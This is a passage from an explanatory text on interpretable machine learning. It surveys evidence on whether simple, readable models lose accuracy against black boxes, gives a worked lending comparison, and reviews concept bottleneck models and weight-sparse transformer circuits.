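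The type of model also mattered. Decision diagrams (trees whose branches can rejoin) could favour either sex on the same data with only 4 questions. But each question can involve a weighted sum of many features, so 4 questions may be harder to read than 9 coefficients.

Langlade and colleagues suggest that if the law required a very sparse model, a company could defend the resulting imbalance as a "business necessity". That defence is much weaker when the company chose the limit itself. On the credit card data, with up to 15 coefficients and the same margin, the possible gaps ranged on average from 21.5 points against women to 12 points against men, so a model with no gap should usually be possible. A bank that defends a biased 9-coefficient model on the grounds of its size limit should have to show that its staff couldn't handle 15.

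## Finding out whether a simpler model costs accuracy

A designer who limits a model's size needs to know how much the limit reduces accuracy. If a tree with 8 leaves makes no more errors than a neural network, there is little reason to use the network. If the tree makes twice as many errors, its readable rules may not make up for the additional people it misclassifies. Researchers have argued for years about which case is more common.

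### Two positions

David Gunning managed the explainable AI programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency. His 2017 chart for the programme compared types of model by performance and explainability. It showed neural networks as the best performers and the hardest to explain, and decision trees as roughly the reverse. People often use the chart to illustrate a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but it described the methods of the time rather than a fixed limit, and the programme aimed to develop methods that would do better on both.

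Rudin calls it a myth that this trade-off is necessary. She objects that the chart contains no data and that its axes have no units. She also thinks it unfair to compare CART, a tree algorithm from 1984, with a neural network from 2018. Her claim is strongest for tables whose columns mean something, such as income or missed payments. She argues that simple models often do about as well as complex ones on such data once someone has prepared it properly.

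Rudin and colleagues extend the argument to images. They also consider the usual choice between an accurate robotic surgeon that nobody can interpret and a less accurate human one, and argue that the choice would be unnecessary if someone built an interpretable robot. That is true, but it doesn't help a hospital that needs a surgeon before such a robot exists.

Both sides could accept that the accuracy gap is zero on some tasks and large on others. Designers still have to measure it on the task at hand, and theory can help them judge whether a search for a simpler model is likely to succeed.

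### Why an accurate simple model may exist

The statistician Leo Breiman noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He named this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as

R(F, θ) = all models f in F for which L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ

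where F is the class of models under consideration, L(f) is a model's loss on the training data, f̂ is the model in F with the lowest loss, and θ (theta) is the margin that the designer will tolerate.

Suppose F contains all trees with up to 12 leaves. In the previous section, the best of these had an error of 19.5%. With a margin of 1 percentage point, the Rashomon set contains every tree with an error of at most 20.5%. The set includes the best tree with 5 leaves, but not the best tree with 3, whose error was 22%.

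Semenova and colleagues measure the size of the set by the Rashomon ratio, which is the share of all models in F that belong to it. They then ask how likely it is that a simple model is among them. In their easiest case, the simple models are scattered through F as if someone had picked them at random. If a proportion *r* of all models is good enough, the chance that *n* simple models include at least one good one is roughly

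1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

With *r* = 1%, 100 simple models give a 63% chance and 500 give more than 99%. With *r* = 0.1%, 500 give only a 39% chance. Semenova and colleagues calculate that in a class of 100,000 models, their full accuracy guarantee requires 526 simple models to hold with 99% probability if the ratio is 1%, and 5,156 if it is 0.1%.

The paper describes this case as artificial, since nobody picks simple models at random. A second argument replaces the assumption of random scattering with two conditions. The loss must be smooth, meaning that a small change to a model changes its loss only a little, and every complex model must have a simple one close by. If both hold and the Rashomon set is large enough, some good complex model lies well inside the set, so the simple model close to it is in the set too.

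This doesn't guarantee a readable model for every task. The second condition can fail badly, as it does for image classifiers, because short rules about single pixels don't come close to what they compute. In these theorems, "simple" only means that the model belongs to a smaller class, and people may still find it unreadable. The guarantee about new cases depends on a version of the Rashomon set that nobody can measure, because it uses the error on all possible cases instead of the training data. Even when a good simple model exists, finding it may take an impractical amount of computing.

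Semenova and colleagues suggest an easy test: if several standard algorithms perform about equally well on a dataset without overfitting, the Rashomon set is probably large, so searching for a readable model is probably worthwhile. They also trained models of increasing size on 52 datasets. On every dataset, the best model's error fell and then levelled off as the share of good models began to shrink. The model size at which this change occurred was often a good one to choose.

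### The effect of noise

Noise in the outcomes tends to make simple models more competitive. Suppose a complex rule and a simple rule agree about 900 of 1,000 applicants, and the complex rule is right about the other 100. The simple rule's error rate is then 10 percentage points higher. If unforeseeable events, such as an illness or a lottery win, reverse the outcomes for 40 of those 100 people, the complex rule is right about 60 of them and the simple rule about 40, so the gap shrinks to 2 points. If the Rashomon set includes every rule within 3 points of the best one, it now includes the simple rule.

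*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) develops this argument for noisy labels. Noise makes large models overfit, which leads analysts to choose a smaller class of models. The paper also finds that, even if they don't, noise tends to increase pattern diversity, the average number of cases on which two models in the Rashomon set disagree. More disagreement means that the set could contain more models, including simple ones. This tendency doesn't show that the set for any particular dataset contains a model someone can read.

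Criminal justice, lending and medicine all involve noisy outcomes, so the argument covers many of the decisions for which people most want explanations. It is weaker when a lender needs more than a yes or no. If applicants with a 5% chance of default and applicants with a 15% chance would both get loans, a model that can't tell them apart loses no accuracy. But a lender that sets interest rates by risk would lose money by treating the two groups alike.

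### Listing all the good trees

For small decision trees, designers can list the Rashomon set instead of guessing its size. A tree's first question splits the applicants into two groups, and the best way to handle one group doesn't depend on how the tree handles the other, so the algorithms can search each side separately. The tree's total loss is the sum of the losses on the two groups. As with branch and bound, the algorithms discard any subtree whose loss already puts every tree containing it outside the margin.

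In 2025, Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues introduced SORTD, a faster method that produces the trees in order from best to worst. Suppose the first question splits the cases into two groups, and the three best subtrees make 10, 12 and 15 errors on one group and 20, 21 and 25 on the other. The best complete tree makes 10 + 20 = 30 errors, the next makes 10 + 21 = 31, then 12 + 20 = 32 and 12 + 21 = 33. If the limit is 33 errors, the algorithm can stop there without forming the other five combinations. A user who runs out of time still has the best trees found so far. The developers report that SORTD is up to 100 times faster than earlier methods.

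The lender can then search the list for a tree that its staff find natural, or one that treats men and women more equally. Additive models offer a similar choice. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) describes some that predict bicycle rentals about equally well but have noticeably different curves.

The lender can only find out how much accuracy it loses by using a small tree if it compares small trees directly with the best neural network. Even a complete list of good small trees isn't enough, because the network might be far more accurate than every tree on the list.

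### Comparisons on many datasets

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They searched extensively for good settings, using 68,500 runs in total, or about 245 per model on each dataset. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability on tabular data. This counts against the claim that only a black box can be accurate, though black boxes may still have been more accurate on some of the 20 datasets.

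Additive models lose performance where interactions between many features dominate, according to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026). For example, a drug might be dangerous only for patients who are over 70, have weak kidneys and take a certain second drug. An additive model with pairwise terms can't fully represent a danger that depends on all three factors.

*Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* (INSEAD Knowledge, 2023) describes an analysis of nearly 100 classification datasets, from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy prediction, by researchers at INSEAD and the University of Antwerp. In almost 70% of the datasets, a more explainable model could replace a black box without a loss of accuracy. The article recommends using a simple model as the benchmark that a black box has to beat. In one of its examples, a loan default model simple enough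 for most bank customers to understand was just under 1% less accurate than a black box. The article also notes that COMPAS is no more accurate than a model using only age and criminal history.

The 70% figure is encouraging for someone starting a project, but it can't establish whether a simpler model would be less accurate on a particular dataset. More than 30 of every 100 datasets showed a loss, and the article doesn't give the size of those losses or how small a difference counted as "no loss". According to INSEAD Knowledge, black boxes are also likely to have the advantage with images, audio and video, where a simple model is sometimes not feasible.

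The choice among readable models can matter as much as the choice between a readable model and a black box. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and allowed each up to 50 trials to find good settings. In the 137 tasks that predicted a number, the additive models known as EBMs ranked first. A group that included symbolic regression, which searches for a short mathematical formula, came next, and plain linear models were near the bottom. In the 79 yes-or-no tasks, EBMs had a slight lead, and most of the others overlapped too much for a stable ranking.

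The researchers tried to predict the best method from properties of the data, such as the number of features and how linear the relationships were. This worked reasonably well for tasks that predict a number, but hardly at all for yes-or-no tasks. A lender deciding whether to approve loans therefore has to try several readable models rather than choose one based on the properties of its data.

The study can show how extra simplicity affects accuracy within one family of models. It includes no black boxes, so it can't show how interpretable models compare with them. Linear models that dropped unneeded features were about as accurate as those that kept them. GOSDT, the exact search for small trees, produced much smaller trees than the classic algorithm with only slightly worse predictions, though it took up to 100 times as long to train. Adding squares and products of features to a linear model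 improved its numerical predictions but produced formulas with far more terms.

That last result is a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy in two models that researchers would both call interpretable. Obster also found a trade-off among interpretable models, in a study of bicycle traffic in four cities. So even when a designer doesn't need a black box, the simplest model may be less accurate, and the designer may still have to choose between a model with 5 terms and one with 50.

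### A comparison that included people

Most of these studies measure accuracy but assume that certain types of model are easier to understand. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, measured both accuracy and ease of understanding. They used data on 1,044 Portuguese school students to predict who would fail, and data on 21,613 houses in King County, Washington, to predict which would sell for at least $645,000. They assumed that staff could tutor only a quarter of the students and inspect only a quarter of the houses for tax purposes.

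They tuned three black boxes and four readable models over a large range of settings. As well as accuracy, they measured precision among the top 25%, which is how often the model is right about the cases it ranks highest. These are the most accurate black box, two of the readable models and a baseline that ignores the features:

| Task | Model | Accuracy | Precision in the top 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
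| Students | XGBoost (many small trees combined) | 89% | 77% |
| Students | Logistic regression | 88% | 77% |
| Students | Decision tree | 82% | 58% |
| Students | Baseline | 77% | 20% |
| Houses | XGBoost | 89% | 85% |
| Houses | Logistic regression | 88% | 75% |
| Houses | Decision tree | 86% | 78% |
| Houses | Baseline | 75% | 20% |

The best readable model was almost as accurate as the black box on both tasks. On precision, the best readable model matched the black box for students but was 7 points worse for houses. If assessors inspected a quarter of the houses, about 5,400, the black box would lead them to roughly 380 more houses above the price limit than the readable model would. A county that looked only at accuracy would miss this difference. For houses, logistic regression had higher accuracy than the tree but lower precision, so the choice of best readable model also depended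 on the measure.

Bell and colleagues then recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in real estate. Each person saw one black box and one readable model, each with a list of the features that mattered most to the model overall. The readable model also came with its formula or tree diagram. Some people also saw an explanation of the black box from SHAP, a post-hoc method that divides a prediction among the features. Everyone had to predict each model's output for one case and name the model's most important feature.

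The readable models had no overall advantage (see the first section), and people found them more confusing than the black boxes. Many who saw a tree diagram named the feature at the top or in one of the final branches as the most important, contrary to the instructions. Bell and colleagues think the extra information confused people. In the education study, people who saw a black box with no explanation were the best at predicting its output.

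The finding deserves some caution. Each person answered one question of each kind per model, so the comparison rests on 160 answers per group in each study. With that many answers, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is up to about 11 percentage points, so a moderate advantage for either side could easily go unnoticed. Bell and colleagues also acknowledge that the question about the most important feature confused some people, because it came with a single case but asked about the whole model.

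The paper then says that black boxes may often be both the most accurate and the most explainable models. Its results support this only weakly, because the black box that people saw was a random forest. Nobody tested whether people could understand XGBoost, the black box with the 7-point advantage. The random forest's precision was 78% on houses, the same as the decision tree's, and 70% on students, the same as that of the linear regression that people saw.

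### New competition from tabular foundation models

Most of these comparisons used black boxes such as random forests and boosted trees. Tabular foundation models, the large pretrained networks behind KernelICL in the previous section, have since raised the standard. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, tested two of them against older black boxes and readable models on four collections of classification datasets. TabICLv2 was the stronger of the two, and CatBoost was generally the best of the boosted-tree methods:

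| Collection | Datasets | TabICLv2 | CatBoost | EBM | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 | 69 | 87.2% | 84.9% | 84.0% | 76.4% |
| TabArena-Lite | 38 | 88.0% | 86.6% | 86.5% | 80.6% |
| TALENT | 181 | 83.0% | 79.9% | 77.9% | 73.8% |
| BeyondArena | 98 | 83.9% | 82.4% | 82.5% | 78.0% |

The additive model is practically level with CatBoost on two collections and behind by 0.9 and 2.0 points on the others. This fits the earlier finding that additive models can compete with common black boxes. The additive model is 1.4 to 5.1 points behind TabICLv2. On 119 datasets where the task was to predict a number, its average error was about 25% higher than TabICLv2's. Someone who relies on a comparison from 2022 or 2024 may therefore underestimate how much accuracy they would lose today by choosing a readable model.

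The size of the gap is uncertain, though. Eisenberg and colleagues limited each training set to 1,600 rows, so a lender with 100,000 past applicants might see a different result. They also seem to have used fixed settings for the older models instead of tuning them to each dataset. That would favour a foundation model, which works without tuning.

Their own method, TICL³, first fits one linear formula that approximates the foundation model's predictions. For each new case, it then uses the 400 most similar past cases to fit a correction. The corrected formula, which is still linear, makes the prediction for that case. TICL³ was on average only 1.1 points less accurate than TabICLv2, so it closes most of the accuracy gap.

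But an applicant who reads her formula doesn't learn everything that affected her result. The foundation model selects the 400 similar cases, and a feature with a weight of zero may still have influenced that selection. In simulations where the researchers knew which features had produced each answer, TICL³'s weights identified only a little over half of them. Eisenberg and colleagues describe the method as interpretable by design, which is true in the narrow sense that the formula makes the prediction. The method is closer to the middle of the range when judged by how well people can follow how the system works.

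The results also depend on who runs the test. KernelICL's developers found that using 5 similar cases reduced accuracy by about 1.6 points. Eisenberg and colleagues, who were promoting a rival method, found that KernelICL trailed TabICLv2 by 0.8 to 4.7 points even with 20 cases. Both results could be right, since the datasets and underlying networks differed, but a lender should expect a developer's own figures to be on the favourable side.

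### The manhole project

All of these comparisons use fixed datasets. Rudin and colleagues point out that this leaves out part of how people build models in practice, which is to look at the results, fix any problems they find in the data and try again. A readable model can make those problems easier to find.

Rudin traces her view to a project with Con Edison, which supplies New York City's electricity. Old and overloaded cables can cause fires and explosions in manholes, and the company wanted to know which manholes to inspect and repair first. Its records included free-text notes by dispatchers and accounting entries that went back to Thomas Edison's time. Rudin expected newer, more complicated algorithms to improve the predictions, but they made little difference. Being able to see which information a simple model used did help, because the team could then ask the company's engineers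 whether it made sense and correct the data.

If a readable model helps people clean the data, a benchmark that gives every model the same clean table will underestimate the readable model's value. The manhole project is only one case, however, described by a leading advocate of readable models, and nobody repeated it with black boxes for comparison. A team could also use a readable model to find the errors and then train a black box on the corrected data. The project is still a good reason to build the readable model first, whichever model the team finally uses.

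### How to run the comparison

The lender should start with the simplest plausible model and make it more complex in steps. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with linear models and trees, moving to additive models and then to more complex ones, and carefully measuring performance at each stage. It describes starting with a simple model as good practice even for people who don't care about interpretability.

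Both models need the same features, the same data preparation and similar effort on tuning. Otherwise the comparison mostly reflects which model the designer preferred. In an earlier study, the developers of an additive neural network called IGANN found that it could outperform EBMs. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* found that EBMs were often better, and attributes the difference to the earlier study's use of EBMs without pairwise terms. Leaving out these terms can double an EBM's error, as Koike's results on bicycle rentals showed.

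Comparing a readable model with a weak black box can make the accuracy gap look too small. If Bell and colleagues had compared the decision tree for the housing data with only the random forest, they would have found no gap in precision instead of 7 points. The lender should include at least one strong boosted-tree model, and now probably a tabular foundation model. It should also try more than one kind of readable model before concluding that readability reduces accuracy, because on the student data the decision tree was 6 points less accurate than logistic regression.

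The next step is to plot error against size and find the Pareto front, which consists of the models that no other model beats on one measure without being worse on the other. Suppose the lender tests four models on 2,000 applicants that it kept out of training and tuning:

| Model | Errors | Error rate | On the Pareto front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree with 5 leaves | 420 | 21.0% | Yes |
| Tree with 8 leaves | 400 | 20.0% | Yes |
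| Tree with 12 leaves | 404 | 20.2% | No |
| Boosted model with 500 trees | 370 | 18.5% | Yes |

The tree with 12 leaves is off the front because the one with 8 is both smaller and more accurate. But their accuracy differs by only 4 applicants, and another sample could easily reverse the order. The lender should therefore show the uncertainty in each comparison rather than treat the front as exact. It should also draw a separate front for each family of models, since leaves and linear weights aren't comparable.

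To compare two models on the same test cases, one only needs the cases that exactly one of them got right. If the complex model alone was right on *b* cases and the simple model alone on *c*, out of *n* cases in total, the gap in error rate is (*b* − *c*) ÷ *n*, and an approximate 95% interval is

gap ± 1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² ÷ *n*) ÷ *n*

Suppose that, among 2,000 test applicants, only the boosted model was right about 110 and only the tree with 8 leaves was right about 80. The boosted model is then 1.5 points more accurate (30 ÷ 2,000), with an interval from about 0.15 to 2.85. With 500 test applicants and the same proportions, the interval would run from −1.2 to 4.2. A lender with the smaller test set might report "no significant difference", even though its tree could be more than 4 points worse.

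Averages over many datasets can't replace this test. If a readable model matches a black box on nine datasets and is 20 points less accurate on the tenth, the average gap is only 2 points, although none of the ten datasets has a gap of that size. Reporting "no loss on 90% of datasets" would also hide how large the loss was on the tenth. Published averages are useful for deciding which models to try first.

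The lender can then convert the gap into a number of wrong decisions and their cost. If it handles 10,000 applications a year, a gap of 1.5 points means 150 more wrong decisions with the tree. Suppose 60 of these are loans that default, at £4,000 each, and 90 are refusals of people who would have repaid, at £500 each in lost profit. The total is £240,000 + £45,000 = £285,000 a year. With the same mix of errors, the interval of 0.15 to 2.85 points corresponds to about £29,000 to £540,000 a year. The lender can only roughly estimate the number of mistaken refusals, and each one also harms the applicant in ways that don't appear in the lender's accounts.

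The lender should compare this with the yearly cost of using the boosted model, which includes producing and checking explanations, handling more complaints, and correcting errors that someone reading the tree's 8 leaves would have noticed. If that cost is £600,000, the tree is the better choice across the whole interval, and if it is £20,000, the boosted model is. If it is £200,000, the test can't show which model is better, and the lender needs more test cases. Four times as many would roughly halve the width of the interval.

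## Making neural networks and language models more readable

Most of the evidence that readable models can compete with black boxes comes from data in tables, where each column means something to people. A lender that values houses from photographs or reads letters from applicants has no such columns. A small colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, none of which means anything alone. Almost all the numbers change if the photographer takes one step to the left, even though the house is the same, so a rule about the brightness of pixel 5,000 would be useless despite being short.

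A single word means more than a single pixel, but its meaning depends on the words around it. A model that scores each word separately could subtract points for "missed" in "I have missed a payment" and add them back for "never" in "I have never missed a payment". It would then also add points for "never" in "I have never had any savings".

An accurate model for images or text has to build its own features between the input and the output, such as edges, shapes and phrases. A neural network builds these features in layers, without anyone specifying them. Limiting the number of inputs can make a model for tabular data readable, but it helps little with images or text. The designer has to make the intermediate features readable, either by choosing them in advance or by training the network so that people can work out what they are.

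### Why single neurons resist reading

A neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs one number, called its activation. Most neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to many unrelated things. A neuron would be easier to interpret if it stood for only one thing, such as damp in a network that values houses.

The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several of them. For example, a network with two neurons that has to represent three features could mark damp with the first neuron, a garage with the second, and a thatched roof with both. Someone who looks only at the first neuron can't tell damp from thatch. The network makes few mistakes as long as damp houses with garages are rare.

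*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) measured the problem in small language models trained on children's stories. For each of 100 neurons, another language model read the texts that activated the neuron most and wrote a description of them. It then used the description to sort 20 new texts into those that activated the neuron and those that didn't. For neurons in an ordinary model, it sorted only 60.5% of the texts correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

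The researchers also trained a model in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in a layer could be active at once, which made each neuron specialise. When they trained an ordinary layer to imitate such a layer, each neuron in the ordinary layer mixed about 150 of the specialised neurons.

### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model avoids the problem by fixing the features in advance. One part of the network predicts concepts that people have named, and a second part makes the decision from those concepts alone. For the house photographs, the second part might be

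value = £200,000 − £15,000 if damp − £30,000 if a wall is cracked + £10,000 if the roof is new

The estimate for a damp house with a new roof is £195,000. If a surveyor sees that the "damp" is only a shadow, she can correct that one concept, and the estimate rises to £210,000. Researchers call this kind of correction an intervention, and it is one of the design's main attractions because a person can fix a mistake without understanding the network.

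To train the first part, the designer needs examples labelled with both the concepts and the final answer. People can add these labels, or a model trained on both images and text can do it more cheaply. One standard test set covers 200 bird species and has 112 concepts.

However, the explanation covers only the concepts, so the surveyor learns that the model found damp but not which pixels led to that finding. The concept scores can also contain information that their names don't describe, a problem called concept leakage. For example, if the first part outputs a damp score of 0.62 instead of a plain yes or no, the model may learn during training to encode something else about the house in the exact decimals.

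The most common complaint is that the model loses accuracy when its list of concepts is incomplete, and people can seldom list everything that matters. If nobody included a concept for a nearby motorway, the model has to give the same value to two houses that differ only in that, even when the motorway is visible in the photograph.

### Letting other information through

Many later designs add a side channel that carries information from the input to the decision without passing through the named concepts. This usually restores the lost accuracy, but the damp and the cracks may no longer be the real reasons for the estimate. In the extreme case, the network works out the value using only the side channel.

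Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, proposed a measure of this cost. They run each case twice, once normally and once with the side channel replaced by something that doesn't depend on the case, such as its average over the training data. The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is

SIS = cases where the prediction stays the same ÷ all cases

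A model that scores 100% would make the same predictions from the concepts alone. If the prediction changes in 400 of 1,000 test cases, the score is 60%. Debot and Marra put the margin of error in this example at 2 percentage points, but the inequality they use gives about 4.3 points.

The score has the same form as fidelity, so a lender should calculate it separately for refusals too. A model with an SIS of 90% could still depend on the side channel for every refusal.

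Debot and Marra also use the idea in training, adding a penalty for any difference between the two sets of predictions. They tested it on photographs of celebrities and on pairs of handwritten digits that the model had to add up. Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their side channels, even on the digits, where the concepts contain everything the task needs. With the penalty, some models worked without the side channel and lost almost no accuracy. A simple model that judged whether a celebrity was young was 84.75% accurate with the penalty and 84.94% without it. The penalty also led this model to give its largest weights to concepts such as grey hair, whereas many of them had belonged to unnamed neurons without it.

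The penalty works less well when the second part of the model is too simple for the task. Suppose a lender's model should flag any contract that exactly one of two parties has signed. A weighted sum of the two concepts can't do this. If the total is below the threshold with no signatures and above it with either one, it must also be above it with both. A side channel can supply the missing combination, so the model will rely on it even though both signatures are among its concepts. On the digits, models with a linear second part were accurate only when they depended wholly on the side channel, and those that didn't use it were very inaccurate. Making the second part easier to read can therefore make the model rely more on the side channel, which nobody can read.

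### Several formulas instead of one

Another way to recover accuracy is to give the second part more than one formula. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2026) lets the designer set the number of formulas, called experts, and the mathematical operations they may contain. A separate selector picks an expert for each case.

They measured complexity by counting the numbers, variables and operations in all the formulas together. On images of a pendulum, where the task was to predict its horizontal position, the choice of operations had a surprising effect:

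| Operations allowed | Average error | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | 3.80 | 3 |
| The same plus multiplication | 2.12 | 19.3 |
| The same plus sine, exponentials and others | 0.46 | 6 |
| A small neural network instead of a formula | 0.46 | 706 |

When the search could use sine, it recovered the true rule, 8 × sin(angle) + 10, which has six parts. Without sine, it found only approximations. The formula limited to addition and subtraction was short but far less accurate, and the one with multiplication was less accurate than the true rule and about three times as long. Allowing more operations can therefore shorten a formula, though this helps only readers who know what a sine is. De Santis and colleagues can produce formulas for different readers without retraining the rest of the model.

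On real photographs of birds and animals, mixtures of linear formulas offered a good balance. Adding experts helped most when the list of concepts was incomplete. Models built from strict logical rules did well with few concepts but failed almost completely with more than 100. This is to be expected if a rule requires many concepts at once, because a network that gets each concept right 99% of the time, independently of the others, gets all of 100 concepts right only 37% of the time.

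A person can read every formula in such a model, since there are at most five in these experiments. But De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that the selector is a black box. If one formula gives high house prices and the other low ones, the selector may determine most of the valuation by choosing between them. Debot and Marra count the choice of rule in a similar, earlier model as a side channel, and the choice of formula seems to be one here too. A lender could hold that choice constant and see how often the answer changes.

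### Training language models with few connections

Concept bottlenecks require someone to name the concepts in advance, which is hardly possible for a model that has to continue any text. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI instead let the network learn its own features but allowed it very few connections, hoping this would force it to keep those features separate.

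A transformer, the type of network used in today's language models, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, and each position in the list is called a channel. Attention layers copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. MLP layers, which are layers of neurons between the attention layers, process each token separately.

The OpenAI team trained such models on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every part of the model to zero, and they gradually reduced the number of weights they kept. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also kept about three-quarters of the activations at zero.

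To test whether this made the models easier to read, they wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model had to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one task, it had to choose between a single and a double quotation mark to end a string. In another, it had to tell whether a variable was a set or a string, which determines what code can follow the variable's name.

For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model, called a circuit, that could still do the task. A circuit consists of nodes, such as neurons and channels, and edges, which are the nonzero weights connecting them. The search deleted nodes by freezing them at their average activation and balanced the circuit's size against its loss on the task. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

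The team compared the sparse model with an ordinary dense model that had the same pretraining loss, meaning that the two were equally good at predicting code in general. At any given loss on the tasks, the circuits in the sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller. The circuits were also necessary, since performance on a task collapsed when the team deleted its circuit and kept the rest of the model.

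### The circuit that closes a quotation

In Python, a string that opens with a double quotation mark has to close with one, and the same goes for single marks. One sparse model does this with a circuit of 12 nodes and 9 edges, which Gao and colleagues could describe completely:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive for any opening quotation mark. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. The first neuron thus records where the mark is, and the second records its type.
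2. In a later attention layer, the model compares the last token with each earlier one. It uses the first neuron's signal for the comparison, so the opening mark matches strongly and the words in between hardly match at all.
3. The attention layer copies the second neuron's signal from the opening mark to the last token. A positive signal makes a double mark more likely as the next token, and a negative signal makes a single one more likely.

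Suppose, for illustration, that the opening quotation mark gets a matching score of 5 and each of the ten words after it gets 0. Attention turns these scores into shares by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total, so the mark gets 148 ÷ (148 + 10), or about 94%. If the type signal is +1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 for ordinary words, the last token receives about +0.94 when the mark is double and −0.94 when it is single.

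The task uses 9 of the 41 edges that connect this circuit's neurons and attention channels to the rest of the network. Some of these parts may therefore also serve other functions. Gao and colleagues found that only some of the nodes kept a single meaning across all the training data.

They also worked out how a model decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The full model did make this mistake on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is some of the best evidence in the paper, because the description correctly predicted behaviour outside the examples it came from.

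Gao and colleagues examined only three tasks in this detail, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. The bracket circuit has 283 edges to the rest of the network, and they doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without already knowing the task.

### What sparsity and size each change

In a model of fixed total size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller and easier to read, but the predictions worse. Increasing the total size improves this tradeoff. When the network grew but the number of nonzero weights stayed the same, both ability and readability improved, probably because the network had more neurons to keep its features apart and fewer connections to each neuron.

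This suggests that the trade-off can be improved, but according to Gao and colleagues, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. It also remains difficult to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They conclude that nobody will be able to use this method to build a leading model or fully explain one. They also warn that some complex behaviour may have no simple description.

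As a possible way around this problem, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one and learned translations between the two sets of activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. They tested only two features in a four-layer model, so the method is still far from practical use.

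Removing weights from a network after training may not have the same benefit. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning an image model made its weights, but not its computation, more modular.

### Whether the circuit shows what the model does

A small circuit can perform a task without showing how the full model performs it. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained his own small sparse models on simple stories. Their circuits were smaller than those in dense models on two of three tasks, but the advantage was weaker and less consistent on the third. He then looked for circuits that misrepresent how the model works.

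First, he invented a nonsense task in which the model had to continue a story with "is" instead of "he" after a man's name, and "when" instead of "she" after a woman's. The pruning method found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task needed about 10 nodes. No one would expect a language model to contain a mechanism for the nonsense version, so the pruning method must have assembled one from parts that do other things.

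Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". The two people always had opposite genders in the examples used for pruning, so a circuit could succeed by finding the first person's gender or by using a shortcut, which was to take the opposite of the second person's. The shortcut fails when both people are men or both are women. The full model got 81% of those cases right, so it can't have been relying on the shortcut. But when Drori repeated the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, many of the resulting circuits got nearly all of those cases wrong.

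He used zero where the OpenAI team used average activations, which gives smaller circuits that may be less faithful. He blames the pruning method and leaves open whether sparse training is worthwhile. The evidence for the quotation and bracket circuits goes beyond their size, since Gao and colleagues checked their descriptions of the circuits by changing activations and predicting errors. But the figure of 16 is a ratio of sizes and doesn't measure how much easier the circuits are to understand. Before relying on a circuit, a developer should test it on cases that weren't used in pruning.

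Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided choosing tasks at all. They took one weight at a time, set it to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short test for those places, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'". To pass, a description had to account for at least three-quarters of the weight's effect while applying to no more than half of the text, and the text outside it had to account for no more than a quarter. The strictest version repeated the check on ten new samples of text:

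| Model | Nonzero weights that pass on one new sample | Nonzero weights that pass the strictest version |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse models have a clear advantage, which grows as the test gets stricter. The exact percentages are less certain, because they varied by up to 30 points depending on which language model wrote the descriptions. The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31%, which is more favorable than the strictest results.

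Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also say that the great majority of weights in these models have explanations, but this is true only because they count the zeros, which make up about 98 or 99% of the weights and do nothing. At least 85% of the nonzero weights failed the strictest test. Some of these may have a meaning that a short test about neighbouring words can't express. Even when a weight passes, its explanation covers only when the weight matters, not what it contributes.

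### Limiting how many neurons are active

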